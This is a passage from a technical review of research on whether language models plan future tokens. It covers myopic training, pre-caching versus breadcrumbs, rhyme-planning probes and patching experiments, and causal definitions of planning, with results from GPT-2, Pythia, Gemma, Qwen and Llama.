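### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) called preparation for later tokens pre-caching and the by-products of next-token prediction breadcrumbs. Preparation counts as pre-caching even if it reduces the model's accuracy at the present token. A probe cannot tell the two apart because both appear in the activations in the same form. They differ in why training produced them, so Wu and colleagues designed a control that changes the training.

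At each position *j*, the model's loss ℓⱼ is −ln of the probability it gave to the true next token, and training lowers the sum of these losses. The computation at position *i* affects its own loss and, because later positions read its activations, every later loss too. Its training signal is therefore a sum of gradients:

∇ℓᵢ + ∇ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ∇ℓₙ

The term ∇ℓᵢ improves the current prediction. The other terms reward position *i* for producing anything later positions can use, which encourages pre-caching. Myopic training keeps ∇ℓᵢ and removes the other terms by having each position read a copy of the earlier activations that passes no gradient back. The copy has the same values, so the model can still use any information at earlier tokens, including breadcrumbs.

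The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. If breadcrumbs are enough, it is close to zero. The gap describes an architecture and a kind of data, not any particular trained model, so an ordinary model might use a lot of its capacity for preparation even though a myopic model would do equally well without it. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also train a model that reads the activations at earlier tokens from a frozen ordinary model and only has to predict the next token. Its advantage over the ordinary model measures how much worse the ordinary model predicts the next token because it also prepares for later ones.

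Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training produces a truly myopic model, but only under conditions such as a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not meet. Part of a measured gap may therefore arise because training works less well without the deleted terms.

### A task that demands preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation pays. Each position *n* receives a random number *x*ₙ and a switch that is on with probability *p*. When the switch is off, the correct output is *x*ₙ. When it is on, the correct output is

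sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)

This sum leaves out the sine of the position's own number, so computing that sine doesn't help with the current output, but any of the next ten positions may need it. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up ten stored sines in its second. Without this preparation, it has to compute all ten sines at once in its last layer.

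| Probability that the switch is on | Myopic training, loss | Ordinary training, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

These losses are divided by *p*, and a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned almost nothing about the sum. The ordinary models prepared sines for later positions even when those sines were seldom needed. With *p* = 0.01, the chance that no later position uses a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

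Linear probes could read sin(10*x*ₙ) from the first layer of the ordinary models. The probes could not have computed it themselves, because the correlation between *x* and sin(10*x*) is below 10⁻²⁰. The baseline for a linear probe on the raw input is therefore zero by construction, and no Sokoban or chess probe has such a baseline.

The experiment shows that transformers learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. But the stored sine is a partial result computed from a number the model has already seen and kept because a later position may need it, not a guess about the future. Pre-caching in this sense includes simply storing partial results, so a large myopia gap is not by itself evidence of look-ahead.

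### A small gap in GPT-2, a larger one at scale

For natural text, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens. They compared an ordinary model with a myopic one, the model that uses a frozen ordinary model's activations, and a model that has no access to earlier tokens.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the true next token |
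|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| Next token only, with a frozen model's earlier activations | 3.26 | 3.8% |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 0.5% |

The myopia gap is 0.12, while removing all access to earlier tokens raises the loss by 2.05. The myopic model therefore keeps about 94% of the benefit of context, although its training did not reward earlier computations for being useful later. Preparing for later tokens also raises the ordinary model's loss at the present token by only 0.02. On longer texts, the myopic model did better over the first few tokens, where it can use all its computation for the next prediction, and then fell behind as there was more earlier text it could have prepared from.

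They then ran the comparison on Pythia, a family of language models that differ mainly in size, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From the 70-million-parameter model upward, the gap grew with size. They concluded in 2024 that small language models mostly leave breadcrumbs and that pre-caching becomes more important with scale.

The evidence on scale is weaker than the GPT-2 result. Training the larger models from scratch would have needed too much data, so Wu and colleagues started every Pythia run from an ordinarily trained checkpoint and continued training on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The myopic runs inherited whatever preparation the checkpoint had learned, which could shrink the gap. The large models may also have had too little time to adapt to losing that preparation, which could widen the gap. With sequences this short, the test cannot detect preparation for tokens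 more than 63 positions ahead.

### Features that help neither now nor later

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found another reason why a model might compute a feature that does not help predict the next token. A transformer applies the same weights at every position. If a feature helps at the twentieth token, training strengthens the weights that compute it, and those weights then also compute it at the tenth token, whether or not it is useful there. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. A feature that does not help predict the next token is therefore not necessarily preparation for later ones.

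They divide the training signal for a feature at a given layer and token into three parts that add up to the whole. The direct part runs through the feature to the next-token prediction, the pre-cached part runs through it to later predictions, and the shared part does not run through it. To find out which part built a feature, they train a small model, fit a probe for the feature, and repeat the training with the same starting weights and data order. At each step of the second run, they measure how far each part moves the model toward its final version of the feature.

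In one toy task, the feature that myopic models lack again describes the past. The model reads ten random letters from an alphabet of three and must then output the letter that most often followed "A". Each position has to record whether the previous letter was an "A", which doesn't help predict the next random letter. Ordinary models got the first output letter right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for myopic models.

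Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues measured in GPT-2, so a small model can still have a large gap. However, the two gaps come from different texts and very different models, and the tiny models trained for only 1,000 steps, so slower learning under myopic training may account for part of the difference.

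Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well on the myopic story models as on the ordinary ones, so the models could represent grammar without preparing for later tokens. The pre-cached signal mattered more for a feature that recorded a token's position in the original story.

### Pre-caching and readable futures in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model for this purpose would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues estimated the balance from the finished network. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into thousands of features of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature, they found tokens where it was strongly active, set it to zero there, and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

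*Q* = total change in the predictions for later tokens ÷ change in the prediction for the next token

A high *Q* suggests a pre-cached feature and a low *Q* a direct one. Of 16,384 features, 14,565 had enough effect to analyse. Features with very high or very low *Q* tended to concern code or the formal structure of text. The highest *Q*, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in programs. Strengthening high-*Q* features made the model write more code and punctuation.

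To find which features make later tokens readable, they trained a linear map to predict a token up to five places ahead from the activations at one token, and measured how closely each feature lines up with the directions the map relies on. If pre-caching made later tokens readable, features with a high *Q* should line up best. The correlation between *Q* and alignment was negative at every distance they tested, so the map relied more on features that mainly serve the next token.

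Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It also refines the 2024 result, because a model can pre-cache a good deal even when a probe of later tokens is picking up something else. For instance, a model may store the fact that a program has opened a definition, and this may shape the code many lines later but reveal little about the token three places ahead.

However, the correlation is an average over thousands of features, so a few features that carry plans would hardly affect it. The map was also trained on general text, where choosing a word in advance is rarely useful. *Q* describes the finished model, not the training that produced it, and the derivation of *Q* assumes that the model predicts its data perfectly.

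### General text as a negative control

*Where's the Plan?* uses probes on general text as a control for probes on rhyming couplets. The researchers had three models continue passages of general text and counted a probe as correct if the true token was among its top five guesses. The probes' accuracy fell steadily as they predicted tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer of all three models were no longer measurably better than a unigram predictor, which relies only on how common each token is.

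In the couplets, the rhyming word comes on average eight tokens after the line break. A probe at the line break predicted it far better than the general-text probe predicted tokens at that distance. The line-break probe's advantage over a probe at the next token also grew with model size. In Gemma 3, the largest difference at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

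The control rules out the possibility that activations reveal any word eight places ahead, but it does not rule out a fixed rule that applies only to couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", then "night" and "light" are good guesses for the end of the second, and a table of overall word frequencies does not capture this. A better baseline would list the most common words that rhyme with the end of the first line, serving the same purpose as the nearest-target rule in Sokoban.

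The researchers then patched activations to test whether the models used the information the probes had decoded. They took two prompts whose first lines end in words that don't rhyme with each other, such as "fright" and "fear", copied the activations at one token from the second prompt's run into the first's, and counted how often the model's next line switched to the second prompt's rhyme. The table gives the results of copying all layers at once.

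| Model | Copying at the rhyme word | Copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Ten other models behaved like the first three, with at most 7% at the line break. Information about the rhyme can therefore be read from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B at the line break, but the models make almost no use of it. They seem to use the rhyme word itself when they produce the rhyme. Replacing activations with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence rarely produced the other rhyme.

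Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break. In that model, the rhyme word lost its influence around layer 30, just as the line break gained it, and the researchers traced the transfer to five attention heads. Each percentage comes from 100 completions of only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be due to sampling chance. The transfer concerns the sound of the rhyme, and the experiment does not test whether Gemma has chosen a specific word by then or whether it shapes the rest of the line to fit.

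### Whether decodability counts as planning

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, use the loosest definition of planning. They say a model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if information about its upcoming text at that scale can be decoded from its activations. This makes planning testable without settling how the model does it or whether it "plans" in a human sense. It also suits their aim of monitoring what a model is about to write. They acknowledge that a complex probe may infer plans that are not there, and that a failed probe does not rule out a plan.

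One study applied two decoders to the activations at the break between paragraphs in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The first pastes these activations into an empty prompt and lets the model write on from there. The second uses a linear map to convert them to an embedding, a vector that summarises a text's meaning, which a separate decoder turns back into words. The study scored each output by its similarity to the paragraph the model actually wrote next.

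| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations pasted into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map to an embedding | 0.55 |
| Model rewriting the paragraph from the full context | 0.82 |

Revealing a few tokens of the answer is a helpful baseline because it shows how much the activations help the probe, which is about as much as seeing five tokens of the coming paragraph. The empty prompt is a much weaker baseline because the prompts that produced these texts listed the topics to cover, so anyone who read them could guess much of the next paragraph's subject. A separate model with the same context but no access to Llama's activations would be a fairer comparison.

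The timing also fits the breadcrumbs explanation. In another model, Gemma 2 9B, the decoded text's similarity to the next paragraph's topic was 0.12 in the tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. At the break, the model has to predict the new paragraph's first word, and the topic is immediately useful for that. Pochinkov and colleagues call the model relatively myopic.

Hanna and Ameisen reject decodability as a criterion. A probe would also succeed on a model that always outputs the same token, or on their counting model, and probes can read information that a network never uses. If planning is a mechanism, they argue, its definition should make claims that an intervention can check. They require a representation of a future token or concept that meets two conditions:

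- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to output that token or concept more than one token later.
- **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write text that leads up to it.

Their example of forward planning alone is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the representation does not cause the model to write the "is" in between, because a model can predict "is" without representing the capital.

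The causal definition is clearly better than the decodability test at telling look-ahead from predictable futures, because every statically predictable future passes the decodability test. Backward planning also corresponds to the part of look-ahead in which a later step shapes the present one. But the causal definition does not cover how the model found the planned word. A word supplied by a stored association would satisfy the definition as long as it then influenced the text before it, just as a stored route could pass the steering tests in Sokoban.

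### Planned words in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen applied their definition to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model can choose the correct article only if it has some information about the noun.

| Model size | Uses "an" where the noun requires it | Features for the planned noun |
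|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never, because it always writes "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Far fewer active when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many active, whether it succeeds or fails |

The causal test changed features that stand for the planned noun, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it much better. The same changes had almost no effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

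Much of the "accountant" feature's influence on the choice of "an" passes through intermediate features that promote one article or the other. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that the planned noun could affect the output only directly, the effects were much weaker. Similarity between "accountant" and "an" inside the network therefore doesn't fully explain the influence. Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is less plausible for the choice between "is" and "are", which the models also make according to a number they have yet to write, as in "there is 1 dog left".

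The result also shows a limit of myopic training. The planned noun helps to predict the article, which is the very next token, so even a myopic model would receive a training signal to compute it. Because myopic training removes only preparation that doesn't help predict the next token, a model could plan in this way and still have a myopia gap of zero.

Couplets gave a mostly negative result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When the researchers weakened the features for the first line's rhyme and strengthened those for a different rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines that the models had written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and had the models finish them while steering toward the new rhyme.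 The models reached the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words of the steered lines had not made it easier to reach.

They did find features in the larger models that seem to be involved in planning short phrases, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". When they strengthened such features while the models continued children's stories, the models often produced the corresponding word, and larger models more often adapted the preceding words to fit it. Few outputs were coherent and also contained the word with the preceding words adapted to it.

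Hanna and Ameisen recount that earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, found both kinds of planning in a couplet, where a feature for "rabbit" controlled both the rhyme and the line leading up to it. The Qwen-3 results therefore do not set a limit on planning in larger or differently trained models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training may discourage planning because it supplies the correct token even after the model has predicted the wrong one. Training in which a model must continue from its own earlier output, such as some forms of reinforcement learning, may encourage planning more.

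### Which controls carry over to board games

The baseline that is given part of the answer would be easy to apply to the Sokoban agent. A researcher could give a nearest-target rule the agent's next one, two or five moves and find how many are required before the rule predicts the rest as well as the probe does. The probe's score could then be reported as that number of moves.

The general-text control is harder to apply to Sokoban. The equivalent would compare a probe on levels such as the corridors with the same probe on ordinary levels, where little depends on later moves. But ordinary Sokoban play is easier to predict than play on hard levels, whereas ordinary prose is harder to predict than a rhyme. The Sokoban baseline would therefore be too high, and a probe that failed to beat it could still be reading a real plan.

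Myopic training would not change the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied, because that network carries nothing over from one move to the next. The DRC agent, however, carries a memory between moves. A myopic version would treat that memory as a fixed input during training, so success on later moves could not reinforce the computation that produced it.

None of the Sokoban and chess studies above reports such an agent. The nearest case is a network that Rofin and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in randomly played games of Othello, not to win. The myopic version trained less stably and never matched the ordinary one, and probes recovered the current board from it much less well. The result comes from a single training run, and the probes decoded the current position, not future moves.

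In the ordinary Othello network, Rofin and colleagues also compared pieces whose colour affects the next legal moves with pieces whose colour does not. For the second group, the direct training signal was indistinguishable from zero, but the pre-cached and shared signals were both positive. The network therefore learns to track parts of the board that matter only later, though less accurately than the parts that matter now.

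A myopic DRC agent would still learn from the eventual reward of each push, so it could learn to avoid pushes that ruin a level. But it would have no incentive to leave an unfinished route in memory for the next move. If the ordinary agent relies on that incentive, the two should perform about equally in short corridors, and the myopic one should fall behind in corridors too long to work through in a single move. However, the agent uses the same weights at every tick, so the weights that extend a route for the present move would also extend it during thinking steps, and the unfinished route could remain in memory as a breadcrumb. Even if the two agents performed equally, the ordinary one might therefore still plan across moves.
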